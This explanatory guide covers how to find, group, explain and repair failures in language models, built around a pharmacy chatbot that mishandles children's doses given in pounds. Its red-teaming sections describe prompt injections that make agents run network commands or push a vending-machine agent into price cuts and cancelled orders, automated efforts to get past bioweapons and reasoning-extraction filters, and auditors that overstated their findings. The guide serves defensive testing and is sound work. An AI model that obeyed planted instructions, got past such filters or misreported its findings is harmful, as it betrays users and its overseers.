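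Grouping the cases correctly proved harder than explaining them. The team compared the models' groups with people's on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is identical grouping. The running list scored between 0.50 and 0.73 on artificial data, where the right groups were known, but only between 0.11 and 0.14 on the real failures. Showing a model all the explanations at once gave similar scores on the real failures, between 0.07 and 0.17. With this second method, GPT-4o's score on artificial data fell from 1 to 0.05 as the number of explanations rose from 100 to 1,000.

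Some of the disagreement comes from wrong explanations, and some arises because there is often more than one reasonable way to group the failures. For the pizza orders, for example, a model merged "wrong topping" and "wrong variables" into one type. A developer might reasonably prefer either grouping, but the choice changes the counts, so they are only a rough guide to which problem is most common.

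The groups also depend on which features the software compares. If it compares only the questions, it will tend to group failures by topic, putting all the ibuprofen failures together whether the chatbot misread a unit or overlooked the child's age. Huang and colleagues designed ProbeLLM to group failures by how the model erred. A language model first describes how each failed answer differs from the correct one. The software then turns this description and the question into an embedding, finds dense groups of similar embeddings, and leaves out isolated failures as noise.

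To describe a group, a language model reads about three typical failures from its centre and several from its edges. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. For the pharmacy, the pair might be a failed question about a boy who weighs 31 pounds and a passed one about a boy who weighs 14 kilograms. The contrast helps the model find where the failures stop. Without the passed question, it might conclude that the chatbot gets children's doses wrong, which is too broad.

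ProbeLLM produced much finer groups than existing tests did. For Llama 3.1 8B, it found 19 groups averaging about 13 failures each, while existing tests gave 4 groups averaging about 60. However, between 32% and 51% of the failures in five target models fitted no group. For Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM left out 37% of the failures, while two earlier methods left out 61% and 77%. Leaving a failure out is better than forcing it into the wrong group, but somebody still has to read the ungrouped failures because they may include a rare and dangerous fault.

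Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers found the descriptions coherent and useful for diagnosis, but the descriptions can still be wrong. The most similar passed question may differ from the failed one in several ways, and the language model may attribute the failure to the wrong difference.

#### Grouping by ability

Another approach groups all the test questions, passed and failed, by the ability they require. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tree. A language model names the ability that each question tests, and the software turns these names into embeddings. It splits the questions into groups that require similar abilities, then keeps splitting the groups until each contains a single question. The language model then works back up the tree, describing each group in terms that cover the smaller groups inside it. On a set of mathematics problems, the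 tree showed that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of those about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that applied trigonometry to geometry.

A low score in a small group may be due to chance, so EvalTree applies a statistical test to each group. Suppose the pharmacy wants its chatbot to answer at least 80% of every kind of question correctly. The chatbot correctly answers 18 of 30 questions about converting units, or 60%. If its true rate were 80%, it would score this low only about 1% of the time, so the weakness is probably real. If it had answered 3 of 5 correctly, also 60%, the probability of scoring that low by chance would be 26%, and the pharmacy would need more questions to draw a conclusion.

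The software reports a group as a weakness only if every sufficiently large subgroup is also weak. If the chatbot did badly on "children's doses" but well on every subgroup except "weights in pounds", the software would report only "weights in pounds". However, EvalTree does not correct for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, a tree with 200 groups could produce up to ten false alarms if the chatbot's true rate were exactly 80% in each. Zeng and colleagues leave the choice of a stricter standard to the user.

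EvalTree tested its method by planting ten weaknesses in artificial test results and trying to recover them. For most report lengths, it did better than the best results of two earlier methods. The tree shows where a model is weak but not how it goes wrong. It also works best with a fixed set of questions, because an adaptive search would skew the share of correct answers in each group.

#### Grouping by which models fail together

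*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, rather than by subject. If the same models fail two tasks, both tasks may require a skill those models lack. Saban took 2,664 tasks from six tests and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models had failed. The software then compared the tasks' pass/fail records across 18 models, with a weight of 0.9, and the meaning of their text, with a weight of 0.1, and found 25 groups. About 87% of the groups contained tasks from at least two tests, such as general knowledge and programming.

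These groups can reduce the number of questions needed to find a new model's weak spots. Saban built the groups from 17 models, used them to choose questions for the eighteenth, and repeated this for each model. With 50 questions, the estimated order of the model's weaknesses had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 means the same order. Choosing questions at random gave 0.34, and dividing them among the six tests gave 0.64. The advantage disappeared with larger samples. At 500 questions, using the groups reached 0.82, while choosing the questions on which models were most uncertain reached 1.00.

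To use this approach, a developer with one chatbot has to run the same questions on many models, and shared failures don't prove a shared cause. Twelve of the 18 models also had no results for three of the six tests. Saban filled in the missing results with each model's average, so some of the similarity between tasks is artificial.

### When the fault is in the test

A group of failures sometimes comes from a fault in the test rather than the model. Zeng and colleagues found such a fault in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In a group of requests about ethical and sensitive communication, two small, weak models ranked far above GPT-4. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A developer who trusted this ranking and tried to raise GPT-4's place in it would have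 made the model less safe.

Saban's work includes 630 tests of agents, models that can run programs. Each agent received a software task that contained a hidden instruction to send data out over the network. A language model judged from the transcript whether the attack had succeeded, while the test environment recorded whether the agent had run a network command. For three families of attack, the table gives the judged success rate and then the rate at which agents actually ran a network command.

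| Target | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 30% | 0% / 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% / 0% | 77% / 92% | 66% / 70% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96% / 0% | 96% / 98% | 81% / 58% |

In family A, the judged success rate was 73 to 100 percentage points too high. The agents described what the harmful program would do, or wrote it out as a dry run, but never ran it. In the other two families, the judged rate was usually too low. For Sonnet 4.6 in family B, the judge reported no successes in 30 tests, although the agent had run a network command in nine of them. A developer who relied on the judge would have worked on the harmless behaviour in family A and missed the dangerous behaviour in family B.

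Saban presents these results as three groups found by the same method as the others. The groups are weak evidence for the method, because there were only nine combinations of attack and model to group, and the pattern is easy to see in the table without it. The finding about the judge came from comparing its verdicts with a record of what the agents did, so it doesn't depend on the grouping.

The same study contains other signs of faulty tests. In a set of 363 conversations, only GPT-5.4 failed almost every task in one group of 21, which Saban attributes to the testing software. The 2,664 single questions may have a larger problem. According to the published counts, all four leading models failed 356 of 500 questions from the MMLU exam and 453 of 500 basic programming exercises. Much older models answer most questions of both kinds correctly, so scoring errors seem a more likely explanation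 than a weakness shared by all four. If so, some of the 25 groups describe scoring errors rather than model failures.

A developer should read several failed answers from a group before trying to explain it. The scoring is especially worth checking when every model fails, only one model fails, or a weak model beats a strong one.

### Testing an explanation with matched pairs

An explanation is useful if it correctly predicts which new prompts will fail. Suppose a search finds twelve dosing questions that the pharmacy's chatbot gets wrong. All twelve give the child's weight in pounds, while the most similar questions that the chatbot gets right give the weight in kilograms. The natural explanation is that the chatbot mishandles pounds.

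The twelve failures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If the attacker model used pounds in 95% of its questions, there would be a 54% chance (0.95^12) of all twelve failures involving pounds even if the unit made no difference. The questions in kilograms that the model passed add some evidence, but they may also involve older children or different medicines.

The tester therefore writes 20 new pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair ask about the same child and medicine and differ only in the unit of weight, such as "31 pounds" and "14 kilograms", so the right dose is the same for both. The chatbot fails 15 of the 20 questions in pounds and 2 of the 20 in kilograms.

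To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester looks at the pairs in which the chatbot failed only one of the two questions. If the unit made no difference, the failure in each such pair would be equally likely to be in pounds or in kilograms. The totals allow several possible splits. If the chatbot also failed the pounds version in both of the pairs where it failed in kilograms, then it failed only in pounds in 13 pairs and only in kilograms in none. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.02% of the time. If it passed the pounds version in both of those pairs, the split is 15 to 2, which would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation in either case.

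The tester changed only how the weight was given, so that change makes the chatbot fail more often on questions of this kind. The chatbot may be ignoring units, or it may have trouble with larger numbers, since a weight is a larger number in pounds than in kilograms. The tester can check this by asking about children who weigh 31 kilograms. The tester can also look at the wrong doses the chatbot has already given. If it ignores the unit, each should be 15 milligrams times the number in the question, as 465 is 15 times 31.

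Twenty questions are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, since 15 failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The two failures in kilograms need another explanation. The pairs don't show what happens with weights in stones, or how many parents use pounds. Because the chatbot's answers vary, the tester should ask each question several times.

#### Several suspected causes

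Failures often have several suspected causes, which can interact. Yang therefore adds suspected causes to problems the model solved and removes them from problems it failed. The software then measures accuracy with each combination of causes and divides the drop in accuracy among them using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory. A cause's Shapley value is its average effect on accuracy across all possible orders of adding the causes.

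Suppose the pharmacy suspects both pounds and long messages, and measures the chatbot's accuracy in each situation.

| | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|
| Kilograms | 95% | 85% |
| Pounds | 35% | 15% |

Switching to pounds lowers the result by 60 points in a short message and 70 in a long one, an average of 65. Making the message long lowers it by 10 points with kilograms and 20 with pounds, an average of 15. Together, the two averages account for the full 80-point fall from 95% to 15%. Five causes, the most Yang used, already have 32 combinations, and longer lists require much more computation.

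Yang repeated the procedure on samples of different sizes and found similar causes each time, but their order of importance was much less stable. The correlation between rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.71, so one ranking is not a reliable guide to what a developer should repair first. Some causes were also vague. "Overlooking constraints" and "logical consistency errors" describe a bad answer, and it is unclear how to add them to a question. Pounds are a better candidate because a tester can add them to a question or remove them.

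Yang also used variations of a single problem to predict whether the model would solve similar ones. The software changed numbers, names and conditions, and recorded which reasoning steps still worked. On mathematics problems, this cut the average prediction error (cross-entropy) from 4.63 to 0.85. But always predicting a 50% chance of success would score 0.69, assuming Yang used natural logarithms, as is usual. The method therefore seems to have avoided confident mistakes without making good forecasts.

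### Looking inside the model

Matched pairs show which features of a prompt matter, but not how the model uses them. As a language model processes and generates text, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, that encode its intermediate results. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how models work internally, have built tools that translate activations into text.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*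 explains that this test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check whether an explanation is right. The trained versions captured between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations. *LatentQA* instead trains a model to answer questions about activations, but this requires examples with known answers.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to messages written entirely in English. Explanations of these replies suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples, whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. Knowing only that the model sometimes answered in Russian would not have shown developers which examples to correct.

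But the explanations can contain false statements. For example, an explanation for a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for several neighbouring pieces of text.

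They also tested some explanations by changing the model's activations. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to mention a mouse, turned the old and new versions back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using, although half is a modest success rate for such a simple case.

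A harder test used a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Auditing agents with access to the explanations found the root cause more often than agents using other methods, and sometimes did so without seeing the training data. The same caution applies here as with AuditBench, because this model's fault was also planted.

Demand for internal explanations is growing because what models write is becoming less informative about how they reach their answers. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can pay off within 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The company now runs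 production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

These tools also require access to a model's activations. A pharmacy that uses its model over the internet doesn't have that access, so it can only send its evidence to the supplier. Even the supplier should treat an internal explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the text indicates that the model took a child's weight as 31 kilograms, the supplier still needs the matched pairs to find out whether this happens regularly.

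### Whether explanations lead to better repairs

The best evidence that describing a weakness helps to fix it comes from Zeng and colleagues. They had a language model write new mathematics training questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One set of instructions named weaknesses that EvalTree had found, while another described only the general ability that the test measured. With the same amount of training data, the questions aimed at specific weaknesses raised accuracy on new problems 2.5 times as much as the general ones. They also did slightly better than training questions taken directly from the set used to find the weaknesses. In a second experiment, on programming for data science, EvalTree's questions again produced the largest gain.

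Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures that ProbeLLM had found. The models improved on the kinds of questions they had tended to get wrong, and their scores on general tests stayed about the same. The gains grew until the training set reached 150 to 200 examples and then shrank slightly, perhaps because many of the failures were alike. This is good evidence for training on the failures, but it doesn't show that the written descriptions were useful.

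In both experiments, software turned the findings into training data. Neither team, nor Chirkova and colleagues, Saban or Yang, gave developers a report and measured whether they chose a better repair or finished it sooner. People did act on an explanation in the case of the faulty translations at Anthropic, but the tool's makers chose that case to illustrate their work. How much these reports help people is therefore still uncertain. They could also do harm, since a confident account of the wrong cause may be worse than a plain list of failures. The auditors that learned to overstate their findings would have produced such accounts.

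### What to put in a failure report

The safest format separates what the tester observed from what the tester thinks caused it, so that a mistaken explanation doesn't discredit a real failure. It also gives the developer enough detail to repeat the test. The pharmacy's report on the invented failures might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What failed | The chatbot recommended 465 mg of paracetamol for a child who should have received 210 mg. The full prompt and answer are attached. |
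| Standard and judge | The reference book allows 15 mg per kilogram. A rule flagged the answer, and a pharmacist confirmed the error. |
| Conditions | The parent gives the child's weight in pounds. Similar questions in kilograms usually pass. |
| How often | 15 of 20 new questions in pounds failed, and 2 of 20 matched questions in kilograms. The share of parents who use pounds is unknown. |
| How badly | The dose was 2.2 times the correct one. A parent could follow the advice without noticing the mistake. |
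| Probable cause | The chatbot ignores the unit. The matched pairs support this, but the tester has not ruled out trouble with larger numbers. |
| How to reproduce it | The model version, its randomness setting, the product's instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation, with the number of repeats and how many failed. |
| Unexplained results | Two questions in kilograms also failed, and five in pounds passed. |
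| How the tester found it | An adaptive search found the first twelve failures. The tester then wrote the 20 pairs by hand. |

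## Repairing the model and testing it again

Once the pharmacy knows that its chatbot mishandles weights in pounds, it can train the model further, change its instructions, add a filter or stop offering the service that fails. Any of these changes can break something that used to work, so the pharmacy has to test the repaired chatbot before parents use it.

### Choosing a repair

Further training usually means *fine-tuning*, which continues a finished model's training on a fairly small set of good answers. It suits failures too varied to be covered by a rule, such as answers that play down worrying symptoms a parent describes. It requires access to the model's weights or a supplier that offers fine-tuning, and it can change answers to questions unrelated to the failure.

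Changing the instructions takes minutes and suits a model that can do the right thing but doesn't do it without being told to. The pharmacy could tell its chatbot to convert every weight to kilograms and show the conversion. General warnings to be careful are riskier because they can make a model refuse harmless questions, as Samvelyan and colleagues found with their safety instruction.

A filter is a separate program that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It suits failures that are serious and easy to recognise. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. Filters can easily block too much. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a general way past it, but refused too many legitimate requests. An updated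 version was about as robust in artificial tests and raised refusals by only 0.38%. Even a perfect filter only removes bad answers, without supplying correct ones. If it blocks advice that would lead a parent to give a child an overdose, the parent still doesn't know how much to give.

The pharmacy could also narrow the product by sending all questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. This suits failures that could do more harm than the service does good. OpenAI points out that a model that does less is harder to attack, and doesn't consider that useful robustness. That is fair for a general assistant, but a pharmacy can reasonably drop a feature as long as it counts the parents who go without an answer.

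The best repair for the fault with pounds is probably a few lines of ordinary software that convert the weight before it reaches the model. The rest of this section mostly covers failures without such a simple solution.

### Training the attacker and target in turns

A model fine-tuned on the failures already found will still have others, which the old prompts may not reveal. Developers therefore repeat the search and the repair. Anthropic describes a basic cycle in which one model writes attacks, the developer fine-tunes the target model on them, and the process starts again.

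Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, automated this cycle at Meta. They began with 1,700 prompts written by people and built both the attacker and the target from the same 65-billion-parameter Llama model. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts similar to those that had worked in the round before, and the target answered them. One reward model scored each answer for safety and another scored it for helpfulness. The team then trained the attacker on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target on the answers that had scored well on both measures.

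The helpfulness score discouraged the target from refusing everything. In one example, the target flatly refused to write a tweet accusing someone of taking hard drugs. The refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so the software left it out. An answer to a question about dodging taxes explained that doing so was illegal and listed legal ways to save. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so the software kept it.

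Oddly, this design normally trains the target on prompts it has already answered well, while the prompts it answered badly train only the attacker. Ge and colleagues collected additional good answers in two of the rounds. In the first, they put a safety instruction in front of the prompts while collecting answers. They later dropped the instruction because it no longer helped much and could make the improved target too cautious. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept a good one if there was one.

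After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7% when scored by a reward model and by 53.7% when judged by people, and the target was about as helpful as before on ordinary prompts. A reward model had also selected the training answers, so some of the apparent improvement was probably the target learning to give answers that reward models score well, not safer ones. *MTSA* (2025) later applied training in rounds to conversations with several turns.

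### Training the judge as well

A target that trains against a fixed judge can learn which failures the judge misses. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore updated the attacker, the target and the judge in turn. Several other models voted on how to label the latest prompts and answers, and the judge trained on the majority's labels. This keeps the judge up to date with the attacker, but the judge will also learn any error that most of the voting models share.

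The judge sorts the target's answers into three groups, with a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and useful. Suppose the target tries to answer a difficult question and gives a safe, useful answer 60% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. Its average reward for trying is 0.2, which is higher than the reward for refusing. If its success rate drops to 40%, the average falls to −0.2 and refusing becomes the better choice.

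These rewards therefore encourage the target to answer whenever its answer is more likely to be safe than unsafe. That is far too low a standard for children's doses. With a penalty of −9 for an unsafe answer, the rewards would favor answering only if the answer was more than 90% likely to be safe. A developer has to choose the penalty by deciding how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer.

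After the training, Tan and colleagues' largest target, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, failed on 4.4% of the prompts in one public safety test, down from 13.9%, and on 4.6% in another, down from 31.5%. They also tested three sizes of target on programming, science, mathematics and following instructions. The 12 changes in score ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 2.6, so the training did little damage to these abilities. However, none of these four tests is designed to detect whether a model refuses harmless questions that look dangerous.

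The judge also became more accurate during training, but the team measured this on 3,000 examples for which two automatic labelling methods had agreed. Requiring agreement probably removed many of the hardest cases.

### GPT-Red

When attacker and target take turns training, each faces an opponent that stays the same until the turn ends. In *online self-play*, both learn at the same time, each from the other's latest behaviour. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applied this method to safety training. OpenAI used simultaneous training for GPT-Red, with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs for improving finished models.

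GPT-Red specialises in *prompt injection*, where an attacker plants instructions in the hope that a model will obey them instead of its user. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack succeeds. The defenders, a variety of language models, earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. If they didn't have to finish the task, they could resist every attack by doing nothing.

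OpenAI then used the trained attacker to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a similar use of automated attacks to find and patch weaknesses in a browser already on the market.

In the best-known result, GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best production model of four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. The result comes from a single test, OpenAI's hardest for what it calls direct prompt injection. It doesn't show either model's failure rate, and it isn't evidence about unprovoked mistakes, such as a wrong dose.

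OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still work on GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so the rate may be low partly because the test attacks resemble the ones it trained on. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers as well, which is the right response to this problem.

GPT-Red has also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, which an AI agent manages. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then used the attack on the live machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack carried over from the simulation to the live machine, so a developer can learn a good deal by testing a faithful copy of a product, without putting customers at risk.

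OpenAI checked whether GPT-5.6 had lost general abilities or begun to refuse legitimate requests, and reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected. OpenAI gives no figures for these checks, so outsiders can't tell how small a loss the checks would have detected.

### Anvil

Anthropic's system, Anvil, runs many separate Claude sessions at once. Each one attacks a target model and its filters, reads the replies and adapts. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built Anvil because developers have hours or days to test a model before release, while attackers can spend weeks or months on it afterwards.

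In October 2026, Anthropic compared its automated system with people who had been offered rewards for getting past its biological weapons filters. Both worked on the same eight questions with three generations of filters, for a total of 24 combinations. The system's best result was more serious than the best human result in 23 combinations and equally serious in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks to months.

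The human testers still found methods that Anvil missed. Claude sorted samples of their attacks and Anvil's into 54 strategies, of which 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human one and 6 only in Anvil's. The strategies that only people used were generally weaker, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. But a filter trained only on Anvil's attacks might have no examples of them in its training data, which is a good reason to keep human testers.

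Anvil can also measure how much protection a safeguard adds, even one it eventually gets past. On simulated hacking tasks, Anvil needed up to 28 times as many messages with the safeguards on. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 such tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous automated system.

The most useful evidence about repair comes from filters that stop Claude models from revealing their hidden reasoning. Anthropic tested successive versions by replaying stored attacks, letting Anvil adapt to each version, and measuring how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded in real traffic. The table shows how the results changed as the filters improved. Anvil's figures are the number of requests it needed before half of its sessions extracted a substantial amount of reasoning.

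| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

After the repair, Anvil could still extract the reasoning, although it needed at least three times as many requests. If Anthropic had tested only with the stored attacks, it might have concluded that it had almost solved the problem. Attacks in real traffic also succeeded less often, but Anthropic made other improvements during the same period and doesn't attribute the whole decline to its work with Anvil.

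Repeating a full search for every version of the model is slow, so Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. An evaluation with the library takes about three hours instead of a day and still ranks the versions in the same order.

### Letting an agent make the repairs

In the results above, Anvil mainly found weaknesses and compared versions, though Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, describe it as designing better safeguards too. They also tried automating the repair, which they call *blue-teaming*, after the cybersecurity term for defending against a red team.

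One version of Google's Gemma 4 12B had been altered so that it no longer refused requests. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, was given a server with one graphics card and asked to make this version safe again. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote example conversations, fine-tuned the model on them, tested the result and tried again. The agent started every attempt from the same altered model, so it could improve only by applying what it had learned from earlier attempts.

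Skye and Eam excluded biological and medical questions to avoid triggering safeguards. The agent could use 338 development questions any number of times, and they kept another 337 to test the version it finally chose. Another OpenAI model judged each answer three times. The table gives the share of judgments on the held-out questions.

| Result | Official Gemma | Altered version | Repaired version |
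|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with a harmful request | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Refused a harmless question | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The repaired version helped with fewer harmful requests than Google's version. But Skye and Eam had decided beforehand that refusals of harmless questions could rise by no more than five percentage points. The repaired version met this limit on the development questions but exceeded it on the held-out ones. The counts imply only 116 harmless questions, so chance may partly explain this result. A model with a true refusal rate of 5% would do this badly about one time in six.

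Both sets of questions came from the same two public collections, so the held-out questions were new to the agent but similar in kind to the others. Skye and Eam recommend testing with unfamiliar kinds of scenario, different models and human reviewers. Their trial is best seen as a demonstration, based on one model and one run, that an agent can do this work cheaply.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a larger study with more demanding tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 repaired ten known kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best repairs also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in long conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop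 methods for the same benchmarks. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so a pharmacy that has just discovered a new fault would have to write a test for it before an agent could work on it.

### Having physicians check the training data

An automated repair depends on the quality of its training examples, and in medicine a language model may fail to detect an incorrect one. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese medical model of the same name by training Qwen3-32B further on medical questions with reasoned answers. Physicians reviewed the examples, and the team kept 311,088 of the original 362,130 questions, each approved by at least two licensed clinicians.

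Every example comes with a record of the clinicians' scores, edits and decisions. If the model later gives dangerous advice about a medicine, the developer can find the examples on that subject and see how clinicians judged them. This could help in cases like the Russian replies at Anthropic, where faulty training examples caused the problem.

The scale of the review raises doubts about its depth. The team reports that 160 physicians took part over two months. If they supplied both approvals for every example, each approved an average of about 3,900, or 65 a day without a day off. Reviewers also gave about 94% of the examples the middle of three scores for reasoning structure. Those scores may be accurate, but we would also expect them from people working quickly.

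SafeMed-R1 produced about 3 to 5% fewer unsafe outputs under attack than the original Qwen model, a small reduction for so much work. It also averaged 79.6% on medical examinations, compared with 77.7% for the original, so the repair didn't reduce its medical knowledge. Both comparisons are with the original model, so they don't separate the effect of the physicians' checks from that of the additional training.

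Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist also compared SafeMed-R1's answers to 30 written cases about medication safety with those of doctors in their first two years of postgraduate training. The difference in correctness was not statistically significant, but the model scored higher for medication safety, agreement with guidelines and usefulness. These results are encouraging, but the cases were reconstructions, and 30 is too small a sample to assess rare errors well.

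### Checking that the repair worked

Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes its chatbot on 200 questions about paracetamol that give weights in pounds, and the chatbot then answers all 200 correctly. It may have learned to convert units, or only to give smaller doses when a question has this wording. To find out which, the pharmacy needs a *held-out set* of test items that it keeps aside during search and repair and uses only for the final check.

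It is better to hold out whole groups of questions, such as every question about ibuprofen, than to pick questions at random from the same search, because many of those would be near-copies of the training questions. It also helps to add questions from a different attacker model. If the pharmacy keeps revising the chatbot until it scores well on the held-out set, those questions have become development questions and the pharmacy needs a new set.

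A repair can also cause *over-refusal*, in which a model declines legitimate requests. Ordinary questions may not reveal this, because the model is most likely to refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. For example, a parent who has just found a toddler with an open bottle of paracetamol might ask how much is dangerous. Someone planning self-harm could ask the same question, but this parent needs emergency advice at once. The pharmacy should write a set of harmless questions like this and compare the refusal rate before and after the repair. It should also count answers that avoid the question without openly refusing.

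A model can also lose an ability during repair. After training on weights in pounds, the pharmacy's chatbot might start dividing every weight by 2.2, even those already in kilograms. A boy who weighs 14 kilograms would then get about 95 milligrams of paracetamol instead of 210. The pharmacy's original judge would miss this because it flags only doses that are too high. The pharmacy would catch the error by running the 20 matched pairs from the failure report and comparing each answer with the correct dose.

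The pharmacy should therefore retest the prompts that failed before, along with related questions that the chatbot used to get right, whenever anyone changes the model, the instructions or the filter. This includes updates by the supplier, since later versions of ChatGPT have failed medical tests that earlier ones passed. One run isn't enough if the answers vary. A prompt that still fails 30% of the time will pass a single test 70% of the time, and the pharmacy needs nine clean runs to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%.

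Retesting old failures can't reveal new weaknesses, as the results from Anthropic's filters show, so the pharmacy should also run a fresh search against each important version. Before it sees the results, it should set separate limits for dangerous answers, needless refusals and lost abilities, because a combined score can hide a problem in one of them. On Skye and Eam's combined score, the repaired Gemma got 93.3 and the official version 79.5, even though the repaired one refused three times as many harmless questions.

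## What automated tests of medical language models have found

People tested medical chatbots by hand before the first automated tests, and later automated tests reuse some of their prompts. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, recruited 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to stress-test chatbots with realistic clinical cases. The participants wrote 376 prompts, and the team ran each one on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 with and without internet access, and later GPT-4o. Of the 1,504 responses, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate, meaning they could harm a patient, disclosed private information, contained a factual error or repeated a stereotype.

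About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors. One user asked GPT-3.5 for the due date of a patient whose last period began on 1 September. The model tried to add 280 days but gave 30 November, about six months too early. GPT-4 drafted a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, although the user had mentioned planning to leave it in the lobby of the man's workplace.

Treatment plans had the lowest rate of inappropriate responses, at 16.1%, and fact-checking had one of the highest, at 23.9%. But 33 of the 72 inappropriate treatment plans could have harmed a patient, compared with 5 of the 67 inappropriate fact-checks. A developer who counted failures without rating their severity would have wrongly prioritized fact-checking over treatment plans.

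Newer models were not reliably better. The rate of inappropriate responses fell from 25.8% in GPT-3.5 to 16.5% in GPT-4, then was 20.4% in GPT-4o, although the difference between the last two could be chance. Chang and colleagues also report that later versions responded inappropriately to 21.5% of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately. But they calculated that figure by dividing 81 prompts by all 376. GPT-3.5 answered only 279 appropriately, so the correct share is 29%. Some of these reversals are probably luck, because three newer versions answered each prompt and each had a chance to fail. Newer versions also corrected earlier failures. Of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 failed, 85 got an appropriate answer from at least one newer version.

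*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 conference workshop where participants were asked to test models with questions that a well-meaning clinician might send. The 46 participants worked for about two hours in small groups, each with at least one clinical expert. They could use GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 1.5, Llama 3 70B or Mistral 7B, and they reported 32 prompts that had drawn potentially harmful answers.

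One group gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described a significant improvement. In another case, a user asked Llama which of two patients should have priority for a liver transplant but gave a severity score for only one. Llama ranked the patients as if the missing score were lower. GPT-4o, in the role of a joint-replacement surgeon, recommended a new knee for a patient whose symptoms pointed to sciatica or an inflamed bursa.

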